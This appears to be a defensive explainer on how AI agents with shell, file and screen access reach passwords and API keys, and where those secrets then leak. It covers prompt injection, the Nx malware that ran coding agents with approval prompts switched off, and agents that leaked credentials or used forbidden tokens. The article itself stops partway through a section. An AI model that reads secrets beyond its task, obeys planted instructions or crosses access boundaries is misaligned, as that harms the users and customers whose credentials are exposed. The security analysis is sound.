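# Secret handling and access control for AI agents with screen, file and keystroke access

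## What can an agent with screen, file and keyboard access read?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a shell for running commands, a file reader, a web browser, or a mouse and keyboard. People use agents to repair software, fill in forms and operate desktop programs, often on computers that also hold passwords, private documents and API keys, which are strings a program uses to identify itself to another program's service. Secret handling means letting an agent do its job without giving it those values. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Both start with how information gets from the computer to the model.

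### The loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It acts on a computer only through tool calls, which are requests it writes in a fixed format. The program that runs these calls and returns the results to the model is called the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent named Claude Code, explains the distinction in its glossary: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model's context is all the text and images it receives at a given step, so the model can read any password that appears there.

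*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked in January 2026. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the user hears anything. Each new prompt contains the old one in full, so any line a command prints is sent to the model again at every later step, until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

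A computer-use agent runs the same loop with screenshots. As Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation described it in October 2026, the model requests a screenshot, then responds with an action such as a left click at given pixel coordinates or a string to type. The developer's application performs the action and returns a result. For a screenshot request the result is an image, while a click or typed string needs only a short acknowledgement such as "OK". The model can also request several actions at once. It usually ends such a batch with a screenshot request, but if it doesn't, the application may attach a screenshot anyway. The model can therefore receive a screenshot it did not request, showing whatever is on the screen at the time.

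The model normally runs on the provider's servers, while the harness runs on the user's machine, or in a virtual machine or container set aside for the job. The operating system beneath the harness controls whether a running program may open a given file or record the screen. A file can stay unread because the model does not request it, the harness rejects the request, or the operating system blocks the program that tries to open it, and these protections differ a good deal in strength.

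### Secrets, and whose access the agent has

A secret here is any value whose disclosure gives access or does harm. Examples include passwords, API keys, medical records and session cookies, which websites use to recognise a browser that has already logged in. Many of the secrets on a developer's machine are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. For example, an API key copied to another laptop usually works just as well there.

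The first failure listed in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' logins to hardware, is that credentials are "usable from anywhere" and can be read by the agent, the programs it starts and other code on the machine. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these servers, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol that can issue tokens with a narrower scope and a shorter life. While it is valid, even an OAuth token can usually be used by anyone who has it.

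An agent can read such things mostly because ordinary operating systems grant file access by user account, and the agent runs under the user's account. On Linux, every process (a running program) carries user and group identifiers, which the kernel checks when the process tries to open a file. A child process inherits copies of its parent's identifiers, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. So if the developer's shell starts the harness, which starts a test command, which starts a script, the kernel treats all of them as the developer. By default, the agent has no separate account. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

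A user can limit what the agent can read, but has to change the default settings to do so. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox around Claude Code's shell commands was off by default. Even with the sandbox on, its default settings let those commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files.

An agent on the user's desktop can inherit the user's logins as well as files. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) takes as its typical case an agent working inside the user's own session, with the cookies of sites where the user has already logged in. A website then has no easy way to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. The amount exposed depends on which desktop the agent is using. Anthropic advises developers who build on its computer use tool to give the agent a dedicated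 virtual machine or container. But according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's screen control ran on the user's actual desktop as of May 2026, with a permission prompt for each application.

### The read routes

A secret can reach the model by any of these routes:

- Pixels. A screenshot returns whatever the display shows, as an image from which the model can read text, including notifications and windows that have nothing to do with the task.
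- Page structure. A browser tool returns the page as text, often as an accessibility tree, the outline of links, buttons and fields that browsers build for screen readers.
- The clipboard. A clipboard tool returns the last thing the user or a program copied, which may well be a password on its way from a password manager to a login form.
- Observed keystrokes. A program that records the keyboard returns what the user types, including passwords that the screen shows only as dots. Sending keystrokes, which is what computer-use tools do, is a different power, and operating systems put their own limits on recording.
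- Files. A file tool or a shell command returns the contents of any file that its process may open: settings, private keys, logs, the history of past commands.
- Environment variables. These are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often put tokens in them. A command can print its own.
- Process state. The operating system returns details of programs that are already running, such as the arguments and the environment they started with.
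- Command output. The harness returns what a program prints, error messages and debugging logs included.
- Tool responses. An outside service or an MCP server returns a database row, an email or a configuration record, with any secret that the record contains.

Current models can read text in screenshots quite well. In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,960 private details into screenshots from agents' sessions in 16 phone apps and asked vision-language models to recover them. The success rate reached 82.5%. The test measured what someone holding the screenshots could extract, not how often agents leak private details.

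A page's structure and a screenshot of it show overlapping but different content. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, as documented in October 2026, can return elements outside the visible part of the page. Some content, such as an interface drawn on a canvas, often has no useful entry in the page structure and appears only in the screenshot. Anthropic's tool also has optional functions that are off by default. One returns the page's network requests, and Anthropic warns that these often contain tokens in the request addresses. Another runs scripts inside the page with access to its cookies and storage. Clipboard access is less common, but protocli's *Browser Tool* lists commands for reading and writing the clipboard and for managing cookies and storage.

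A shell gives an agent several of these routes at once, so counting it as a single tool understates what the agent can read. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains how the company secures agents in its automation service, first describes a machine where credentials sit in environment variables and configuration files visible to every process. If an attacker misleads an agent with shell tools on that machine, the agent can read configuration files, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), process state and old logs.

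An MCP server on the user's own machine is also a program with the user's access. Bolin noted in January 2026 that Codex's sandbox did not extend to tools from MCP servers, and in October 2026 Anthropic documented the same for local MCP servers in Claude Code. Such a tool can therefore return material that the agent's own sandboxed commands could not open.

### One token in a .env file

Suppose a developer building an online shop keeps the payment service's token in `.env`, a plain text file of names and values in the project folder that the application loads when it starts. No attacker is involved, but the tests start failing because the payment service is rejecting requests as unauthorised, so the developer asks a coding agent to find out why.

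Anthropic lists a likely sequence for an agent asked to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The token can appear at the first step. The application reads the token from `.env` and sends it in a request, which is refused. If the test library prints failed requests in full, the error message includes the token. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, describes how the agent framework then captures printed output and places it in the model's context. A rule against opening `.env` would not prevent this, because the agent never opens the file. The token may also never be written to a saved file, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that tools that scan code repositories for secrets miss such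 temporary output.

Next, the agent searches the project for the name of the token's variable. Unless the search tool skips `.env`, the results include the line from that file, with the token's value. The agent may then open `.env` deliberately, which is good debugging, since an expired or mistyped token is the obvious thing to check. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls the file "a developer convenience, not a security boundary" and warns that its contents enter the tool output if the agent is allowed to read it.

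Whether an agent can read the token from the environment depends on how the token got there. If the application loads `.env`, the variable exists in the application's process and any processes it starts. If the developer's shell loads `.env`, the harness launched from that shell also receives the variable, and so does each command the harness runs, unless the harness removes it. wshoffner.dev's *Secrets, Agents, and .env Files* recommends loading secrets through the shell because the agent then sees only the variable's name in the code. That is true when the agent reads source code, but a command that prints its environment can show the value too. The Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explains that a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. Moving the token out of the file does make it harder to commit by accident, which is the main risk the post addresses.

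If the shop's server is already running in another terminal, Linux exposes its environment through a special file, subject to a permission check. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, the file does not reflect changes that the program makes to its environment after it starts. A token that the shell supplied at launch would therefore appear there, but one that the application then loaded from `.env` normally would not. A token typed as part of the launch command can show up in the list of running processes and in the shell's history file.

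If the agent also controls the desktop, it can reach the token by the remaining routes. The developer has `.env` open in an editor, so the next screenshot includes it. The payment provider's settings page shows the token, which the agent can read from a screenshot or the accessibility tree. The developer copies a replacement token, which puts it on the clipboard. A keystroke recorder would capture a token only if the developer typed it instead of pasting it. When the agent asks how the live site is set up, an MCP server for the hosting company may return the configuration with the token inside.

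A developer may also paste a token into the chat and ask whether it looks right. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats this common habit as a breach in itself, because the credential then spreads to systems designed to store and retrieve text.

### Why a secret gets out

An agent can read the token without leaking it, and most debugging sessions presumably end without a leak. Secrets usually leak in one of three ways. The agent can make a mistake, such as copying the token into a commit or a bug report while doing what the user asked. It can follow instructions that someone has planted in content it reads, which is called prompt injection. Or malicious software can use the agent. For example, a tampered package that the agent installs can run with the user's access and collect the secret itself.

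Prompt injection works because the user's request and a stranger's web page arrive in the same context. Bolin explains that in Codex, each message in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model relies on training and judgement to respect those weights, and nothing mechanical stops it from obeying an instruction in a file. Jones and colleagues point out that planted instructions can also be drawn on the screen, where they enter through a screenshot and get past filters that inspect only written input. As of October 2026, Anthropic had trained its models to resist planted instructions and added classifiers that scan screenshots for them. It still warned developers in its documentation that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, and advised them to keep account logins away from the model.

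## What happens to a secret after an agent has read it?

In the web-shop example, the harness has probably sent the payment token to the model's provider, along with the test output, by the time the agent works out why the payment service is refusing its requests. Most such copies presumably sit unread until somebody deletes them, but the developer has no list of them, and a thief could get the token from any one of them.

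### Five stages from a readable secret to a break-in

Patrick Kenney and colleagues work at Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault for agents. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, from September 2026, they divide the career of an exposed credential into five stages:

1. Introduction. A reusable secret appears in a user's message, a prompt template, a source file, a notebook, a tool definition or the settings of an MCP server.
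2. Propagation. The model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. Trigger. Prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to a request to disclose or misuse it.
4. Execution. The token authorises someone to read, write, delete or publish data, to run up computing bills, or to move on into other systems.
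5. Persistence. The token goes on working outside the agent, session or company it came from.

In the web-shop example, the developer introduced the token by writing it into `.env`, and the failed test propagated it. The sequence may end there. Researchers have studied the trigger stage most, especially prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues argue that keeping reusable credentials out of the model's context can eliminate the first two stages, which is the reason to use a secret broker. Execution is harder to rule out, because an agent that holds no secret can still delete a database it has permission to delete.

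The paper does not estimate how many exposed secrets get from one stage to the next. It scores eight threats for likelihood and impact, but describes the scores as expert judgements and warns against reading them as probabilities. The evidence on how often secrets travel this far therefore comes from individual incidents, one large experiment and some counts by companies that sell secret detection.

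### Where the copies form

The provider gets the first copy of the secret outside the developer's machine. Some providers offer a setting called Zero Data Retention. Under this setting, a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The prompt may also pass through firms the developer has never heard of. For example, OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards requests to many inference providers, the companies that run the models.

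Two incidents from November 2026 show what those records can hold. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, an inference provider, disclosed a breach that exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking program. NEAR AI (2026) found that an intruder on its servers had retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. The intruder could also have watched requests while the server was processing them, which limits on storage don't prevent.

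A harness typically also saves the conversation on the user's disk so that the user can resume it later. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) lists conversation history among the things coding assistants keep in project folders with names like `.claude` and `.cursor`. An agent with a memory feature may write notes for its next session, and a note that the payment token is wrong could include the token. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, lists secrets in model memory and protocol logs among the main risks of MCP.

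Secrets can also end up in generated code. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes how an agent that has opened `.env` to learn a key's name can copy the live value into a settings file, a test or a commit where a dummy value belonged. If the shop's tests also run on a shared build server, the error message containing the failed request and its token goes into that server's log, which everyone on the team may be able to read.

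Saved command approvals are easier to overlook. A harness that asks before running a command usually lets the user approve it permanently, then stores the command's text to avoid asking again. The stored text includes any database password that was in the command. ironPeak's author, who works in security, approved commands this way in Claude Code, passing secrets as environment variables, and later noticed that the approval file was in a code repository and contained database passwords and API keys.

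To see how common this was, the author then wrote a scanner that searches GitHub for public repositories containing assistants' folders and runs a secret detector over those folders, including versions developers have since deleted. About 2.4% of these repositories had sensitive information in their history, and some of the credentials it found still worked. The figure is rough, because ironPeak gives no sample size for it and mentions a scan of only 100 repositories. It also covers only people who had published the folder. Still, developers who habitually commit everything in a project can leak secrets this way without an attacker or a misbehaving model.

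### Malware that borrowed the agent

On 26 August 2025, somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about four million weekly downloads, to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Docker, the malicious versions ran a script as soon as installation finished, on both laptops and build servers. The script quit on Windows, which left macOS and Linux machines at risk.

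The script looked for `.env` files, SSH keys, cloud settings, npm and GitHub tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets, as credential-stealing malware has done for years. Unusually, it then checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q installed. If so, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and gave it an instruction worded as a routine chore, to search the home folder and list files whose names suggested a key, a wallet or an environment file. The agent ran with the developer's access and was already logged in to its provider.

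The script then pushed file paths and contents to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which exposed more secrets. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets in 1,079 repositories. More than 1,100 of the secrets still worked when it checked.

The attack doesn't fit the five stages well. The script's prompt, which Docker reproduces, instructs the agent to record only where the files are, so their contents may never have entered a model's context. The agent served as a search tool with the developer's access, and a model that never repeats a password would have been just as useful to the thief. It's also unclear how much the agents contributed, since the script did its own scanning and the published totals don't separate the two. A sandbox that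 kept both the script and the agent out of the home folder would have helped.

### Agents that leaked by mistake

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, and instead read all the variables set on the computer, including live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

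The assistant itself admitted the leak. An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence because models can misdescribe what they did, and the harness's record of tool calls would be stronger evidence. The behaviour is still believable, because an agent that needs one setting and doesn't know its name can save time by printing them all, and nothing in the output separates that setting from the passwords next to it. Unless the model ran on the company's own machines, those passwords had left the company even if no stranger ever saw them.

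At Together AI, another inference provider, an outsider did use a credential that an agent had leaked. The company's *Security event*, a November 2026 notice to customers, concerns some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had collected samples of prompts to test its software and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One of its AI coding agents, while working on a public code project, committed a credential that gave access to this repository. The outsider used it to download the samples before the company reverted the commit.

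According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. So a careless commit by one company's agent exposed the secrets of customers who had no connection to that agent. The stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Using a decoy alerts whoever planted it, which may well be how the theft was discovered.

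### The Dragos experiment

A canary token is a decoy credential, link or file with no legitimate use, so any use of it reveals a leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, planted canaries in about two million AI prompts and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and Zero Data Retention settings had been ignored.

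From July to November 2026, the team sent the prompts, each with its own web links and credentials, to widely used AI services. The credentials included working keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but the accounts behind them were empty and logged every attempt to use the keys. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that this makes for good evidence because each secret appeared in exactly one request, so any use of it could be traced to one prompt, one model, one gateway and one privacy setting.

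Dragos also investigated which companies a prompt passes through on its way to a model. It put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the request. It also sent slightly malformed requests. Each gateway wraps the error it gets from the next one, so the layers of the final error message show the route. The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

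The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create new users. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried the Zero Data Retention flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

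Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic where it first reached the provider. If that's right, a promise about storage could not have protected those requests, because the thief copied them before the provider could store them. KBY Technologies rightly notes that Dragos's explanation is an interpretation of a pattern, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

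Other leaks happened without a break-in. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), sellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and kept what customers sent. One of them, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. A gateway had been passing some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. McDaniel (2026) notes in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy flag binds only the first company that handles a prompt, and every later one sees the whole prompt. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for blocking secrets before they enter a prompt.

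A Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those flagged for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. But a fetched link proves only that some system read it. The Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) summarises the Chinese developer MiniMax's response to OpenRouter's announcement. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some with the Zero Data Retention flag, stored the addresses in a log and automatically visited some of them. It switched the mechanism off for the affected routes and deleted the addresses. Apart from the visits to the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone else had received prompts or responses.

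An automatic scanner would be less alarming than theft, but it would still break the promise made to the customer, and it cannot explain everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, someone posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened the link on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the link could also have come from a log of extracted links, so the episode shows only that someone kept the link and that people looked at it.

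A canary therefore shows which prompt leaked and often the route it took, but it shows who leaked it only if a single company could have seen the secret. Dragos did not name the three breached providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the gateway had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter did not name the removed providers either, and it is unknown whether they are the same three. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

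The results also don't show how likely an ordinary prompt is to leak. Dragos chose to send two million prompts and chose which routes to test, and cheap marketplace sellers are hardly typical of what companies use. Dragos considers it safest to send requests directly to the company that runs the model. The experiment may also have missed some copying, because a thief who stores a key and never tries it sets off no alarm.

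### Counting leaked secrets

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, as Docker cites it, counted roughly 28.65 million new secrets in code pushed to public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It also found that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole.

The 34% growth figure is somewhat doubtful. Kenney and colleagues quote GitGuardian's earlier count for 2024 as 23,770,171, and 28.65 million is only about 21% more than that. A 34% rise would require a 2024 total near 21.4 million. GitGuardian may have revised its older number or changed what it counts, and either would be normal for a company that keeps improving its detectors. Part of any year-on-year change can therefore come from changes in how GitGuardian detects and counts secrets. Kenney and colleagues similarly note that the 2024 count depends on which formats the detectors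 recognise, what counts as a secret and how the company treats duplicates, and that detecting a secret does not establish that it was live or that anyone exploited it.

The comparison for AI-assisted code is more interesting but less certain. Docker takes it to mean that an agent doubles the leak rate, but the baseline is all of GitHub, which includes AI-assisted code. People who write code with AI may also differ from those who don't. For example, they may be newer to programming, or more often build small programs around a paid service that needs a key. Someone would have to compare similar developers on similar projects to separate the effect of the agent from the effect of who uses it. GitGuardian also sells a remedy for leaks, so a second count from another source would be useful, though this is no reason to dismiss the first.

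### Revocation and rotation

If the web-shop developer notices the payment token in the agent's transcript and deletes the transcript, that removes one copy. The provider may have another, and the build server's log may contain a third. If the agent committed the token, Git keeps it in the project's history even after someone deletes the file. ironPeak recommends tools that rewrite that history. These are worth using, but they cannot remove the token from copies of the repository that other people have already downloaded.

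Revocation happens at the service that accepts the token, so when the payment company stops honouring it, every copy becomes worthless, including those the developer doesn't know about. Rotation means issuing a new credential, swapping it in and then revoking the old one. A team rotating only as a precaution can follow that order and avoid an outage. If the token is known to be public, it is usually safer to revoke first and accept a broken checkout page for an hour. McDaniel cites a case Microsoft observed in which an attacker's AI agent went from scanning GitHub to taking data out of a cloud key store in about five minutes.

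Few people seem to revoke stolen or exposed secrets quickly. Nearly half of the secrets stolen in the Nx attack still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Kenney and colleagues cite academic work that found many secrets in public repositories were still valid long after the commit that exposed them.

Revoking the leaked key may not end a break-in. The thieves in the Dragos experiment tried to use the AWS keys to create new keys and user accounts, which would have kept working after Dragos revoked the originals. The owner of a leaked credential therefore has to check the service's records for what anyone did with it, and undo it. The owner also has to fix the cause of the leak. If the shop's test library still prints failed requests in full, the agent will read the new token the next time a test fails.

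Companies often recommend rotating credentials before they know whether anyone has misused them. Hugging Face did so in June 2024 after it detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* reports that Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, went further in November 2026. It told people who had used three of those models on its platform to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked, to search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke what they found. Rotating API keys without waiting for evidence of misuse seems the right default, since replacing a key is usually easy. Medical records and customers' addresses can't be revoked, so they can only really be protected before the agent reads them.

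### Cleaning logs

Redacting secrets from logs leaves fewer copies for a later intruder to find. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers (the part of a web request that carries the token), cookies, secrets in web addresses, and signed links that open a file for anyone who has them. They would keep an identifier for the connection the agent used, the decision to allow or refuse the action, and an identifier that ties related log entries together. A developer can still see that the agent called the payment service at 14:05 and was refused, without seeing the token.

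Logs have to be cleaned before the harness or test library writes each entry, because they often go straight to a monitoring company and into backups. The cleaning program also has to recognise the secret, which is easier for a payment token with a distinctive prefix than for a password that is an ordinary word. Kenney and colleagues concede that searching by pattern can miss unfamiliar formats. Cleaning the developer's logs does not remove secrets from the prompts the provider receives, so the same filter also has to run on prompts before the harness sends them to the model.

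To keep secrets out of commits, ironPeak suggests excluding assistants' folders from Git on every project, adding a check that rejects a commit containing them, and scanning code again on the build server. The exclusion is a single setting and would probably have prevented the author's own leak. It would not stop an agent from copying a token into an ordinary source file, which the scanner is meant to catch.

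### Planting canaries

Dragos advises developers to put canary credentials in the material they send to AI services and to treat any use of one as a security incident. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a free tool from Tracebit that places canary AWS credentials in automated build pipelines on GitHub. A developer could also put a canary AWS key in `.env` on their own machine, next to the real payment token. Malware like the Nx script would collect both, and if the thief tried the canary key first, the developer would know to revoke the payment token.

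A canary key raises an alarm only after it has been stolen, and only if the thief tries to use it. Automated testing of stolen keys has made that more likely. The alarm can identify the machine that leaked if the key was stored in only one file there, but if the key was pasted into ten projects, it shows only that one of them leaked. Agents can also cause false alarms, because an agent debugging a failed cloud connection may find the canary key and try it for a legitimate reason.

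## Does hiding a secret from an agent stop the agent from reading it?

Usually it doesn't. If the web-shop developer tells the agent to leave `.env` alone, or adds the file to an ignore list, the agent will probably open it less often, but neither would stop the failing tests from printing the payment token. Vendors describe their controls with words like "ignore", "exclude" and "block", and it takes some reading to find out which ways of reaching a file each control covers.

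### Hiding and denying

A display filter is a control that hides a secret from the output of some operations while others still return it. With a read denial, no sequence of operations available to the agent, or to any program the agent starts, returns the secret.

A password field on a web page hides the password only on screen. The browser draws a dot for each character, so neither a person looking at the screen nor a model looking at a screenshot can read the password. But the page has to send the password to the server, so the browser keeps the real characters as the field's value, and scripts on the page can read that value. An agent whose browser tool can run scripts in the page can therefore read the password.

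Docker's agent software can hide a file from an agent without stopping the agent from reading it. Docker's *Ignoring files*, an undated documentation page, explains that by default the agent's directory listings and searches omit anything listed in `.gitignore`, the file that tells the version-control program Git which files to ignore. The agent's file-read tool can still open those files. Docker calls this a display filter and considers it reasonable for build output. To block access, a developer can add an `.agentsignore` file, which uses the same syntax and stops the agent's file tools from reading, writing or editing whatever it lists.

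A shell command can print a file listed in `.agentsignore`, because the check is part of the file tools, which don't inspect shell commands. For an agent with only Docker's file tools, `.agentsignore` comes close to a read denial. Once the developer adds a shell or a language server (a program that analyses source code for an editor), it hides the listed files but doesn't block the agent from reading them.

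The missing property is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Few agent setups come close to this. A harness may check the path in its file-read tool, match text in its shell tool, and check nothing when a test program opens a file.

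Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Ignore files and deny lists do the opposite, letting the agent read everything they don't list. A mistake in such a list tends to leave a file open, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this kind of failure may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, if a developer misspells `.env` in an ignore file, the agent can still read `.env` and keeps working as usual, so the developer may not notice the mistake.

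### Telling the model not to look

The weakest control is an instruction such as "never read .env", either in the prompt or in a rules file like `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that the agent reads when it starts work. No program enforces it, so the model has to notice it, interpret it and give it priority on every route to the file. Anthropic states in its November 2026 documentation that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

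An instruction can express any rule the user can put into words. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes running Claude Code on software that simulates fluid flow. Some files in such software hold unpublished or licensed models of materials and chemical reactions. Roy wanted the compiler, but not the agent, to read those files, because the program can't be built without them. Of the four controls on that machine (a container, permission rules, a sandbox and an instruction file), only the instruction file could state this rule, but it did not enforce it.

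Prompt injection increases the risk. *Agent Authenticator* treats running a safeguard inside the process it is meant to constrain as a separate class of failure, because content that subverts the agent can also subvert the safeguard.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a rules file on four coding agents. The agents worked through small repositories with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. For three of the agents, some repositories also contained a temptation, such as a forbidden route to a service or a broadly scoped access token next to an expired one. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts and put a filter in front of the service to block and log forbidden requests.

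In 90 steps behind the filter, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The filter blocked every attempt. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file helps. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the filter was also always on at three of the four boundaries in the runs with no file and the runs with the rules file, so those runs don't show what the agents would have done without the filter. One result suggests that the file changed behaviour. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model used an access token it had found in the repository in each of the five runs without the file. No token reached the service when the file was present, although in one run the filter had to stop the agent from using an administrator's token taken from a backup file.

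Dhuri concludes that the file "acted as advice". The clearest result, which didn't involve secrets, came from a conflict between two of the file's rules, one to add a safeguard against duplicate requests and one to do exactly what the task asks. Three agents did only what the task asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the safeguard, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A rule about secrets, such as "never read .env", can conflict in the same way with a task such as "find out why the payment service rejects our token", and the developer can't be sure which of them a given model will follow.

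### Ignore files

An ignore file lists path patterns, and the harness refuses a tool call if its path matches one of them. This is better than instructing the model not to read the files, because the refusal doesn't depend on the model. But only the harness's own file tools check the patterns, so other programs can still open the files.

Vendors mostly admit that hiding a file doesn't guarantee an agent can't read it. As of July 2026, Google's *Ignoring files* said that `.geminiignore` excludes files from the tools in its Gemini CLI agent that support the feature, and that other services, such as Git, can still see them. Roy quotes GitHub's documentation for Copilot, its coding assistant, as it stood in October 2026. GitHub's content exclusion keeps named files out of code completions and chat, but Copilot's command-line agent and the agent mode in its editor chat, which could both open files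 themselves, did not support it.

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, an ignore file alone may not keep a secret from the agent. According to Cursor's *Ignore files*, as of September 2026, the agent could not open files listed in `.cursorignore`, and the editor ignored `.env` files by default. However, terminal commands and MCP tools ran outside those controls and might still read the files.

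In *Clarification request*, a May 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, an employee explained that the agent's own tools always check `.cursorignore`. If a shell command runs inside Cursor's sandbox, the operating system also blocks every process there, including build tools and tests, from accessing the listed files. Listing `.env` in `.cursorignore` therefore denies sandboxed commands access to it, but outside the sandbox it only hides the file from the agent's own tools.

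The employee also said that the sandbox applies the ignore list only in folders that are Git repositories. In *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, a user reported the same result from tests on macOS and Linux and asked Cursor to document it. The person who had started the May thread was evaluating Cursor for a company, and wrote in *Documentation feedback* in June that security approvals need to rest on official documentation rather than forum replies. The complaint is fair, because a developer who read only the September help page would underestimate the control in a sandboxed Git project, while one who read only the forum could overestimate it elsewhere.

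Even the harness's own tools can differ in whether they block a hidden file. In February 2026, a user added the folder that holds SSH keys and settings to `.cursorignore` and asked Cursor's agent about a file in it. The file-read tool was blocked, but the search tool returned matching lines from the same file. Cursor confirmed the bug in *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*. By May, its staff listed search among the tools that always check `.cursorignore`, so Cursor has presumably fixed the bug. When each tool has its own check, adding a tool can create the same kind of gap.

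The word "ignore" is also ambiguous. In May 2026, Cursor described files listed in `.gitignore` as left out of its indexing, which prepares a project for search. The September version described them as excluded from "AI context", which sounds much stronger. A user in the forum thread *Security Issue* complained that people naturally read "automatically ignores" to mean the agent can't open the file, when Cursor apparently meant only that it doesn't index the file. The difference matters because most developers are taught to keep secrets in git-ignored files.

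The same pattern can also match different files in different tools. *the many flavors of ignore files* (2026) notes that most tools claim to use "gitignore syntax" without specifying which parts. Its author had found that go-git, a reimplementation of Git in the Go language, handles some patterns in nested folders differently from Git. Docker uses go-git's parser for `.agentsignore`, so a complicated list copied from `.gitignore` may not protect exactly the same files. Plain filenames such as `.env` are safer.

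### The Register's test of .claudeignore

In early 2026, journalists at The Register asked Claude how to keep it from reading a `.env` file. It recommended listing the file in `.claudeignore` and said that "Claude Code will refuse to read any files matching patterns listed there."

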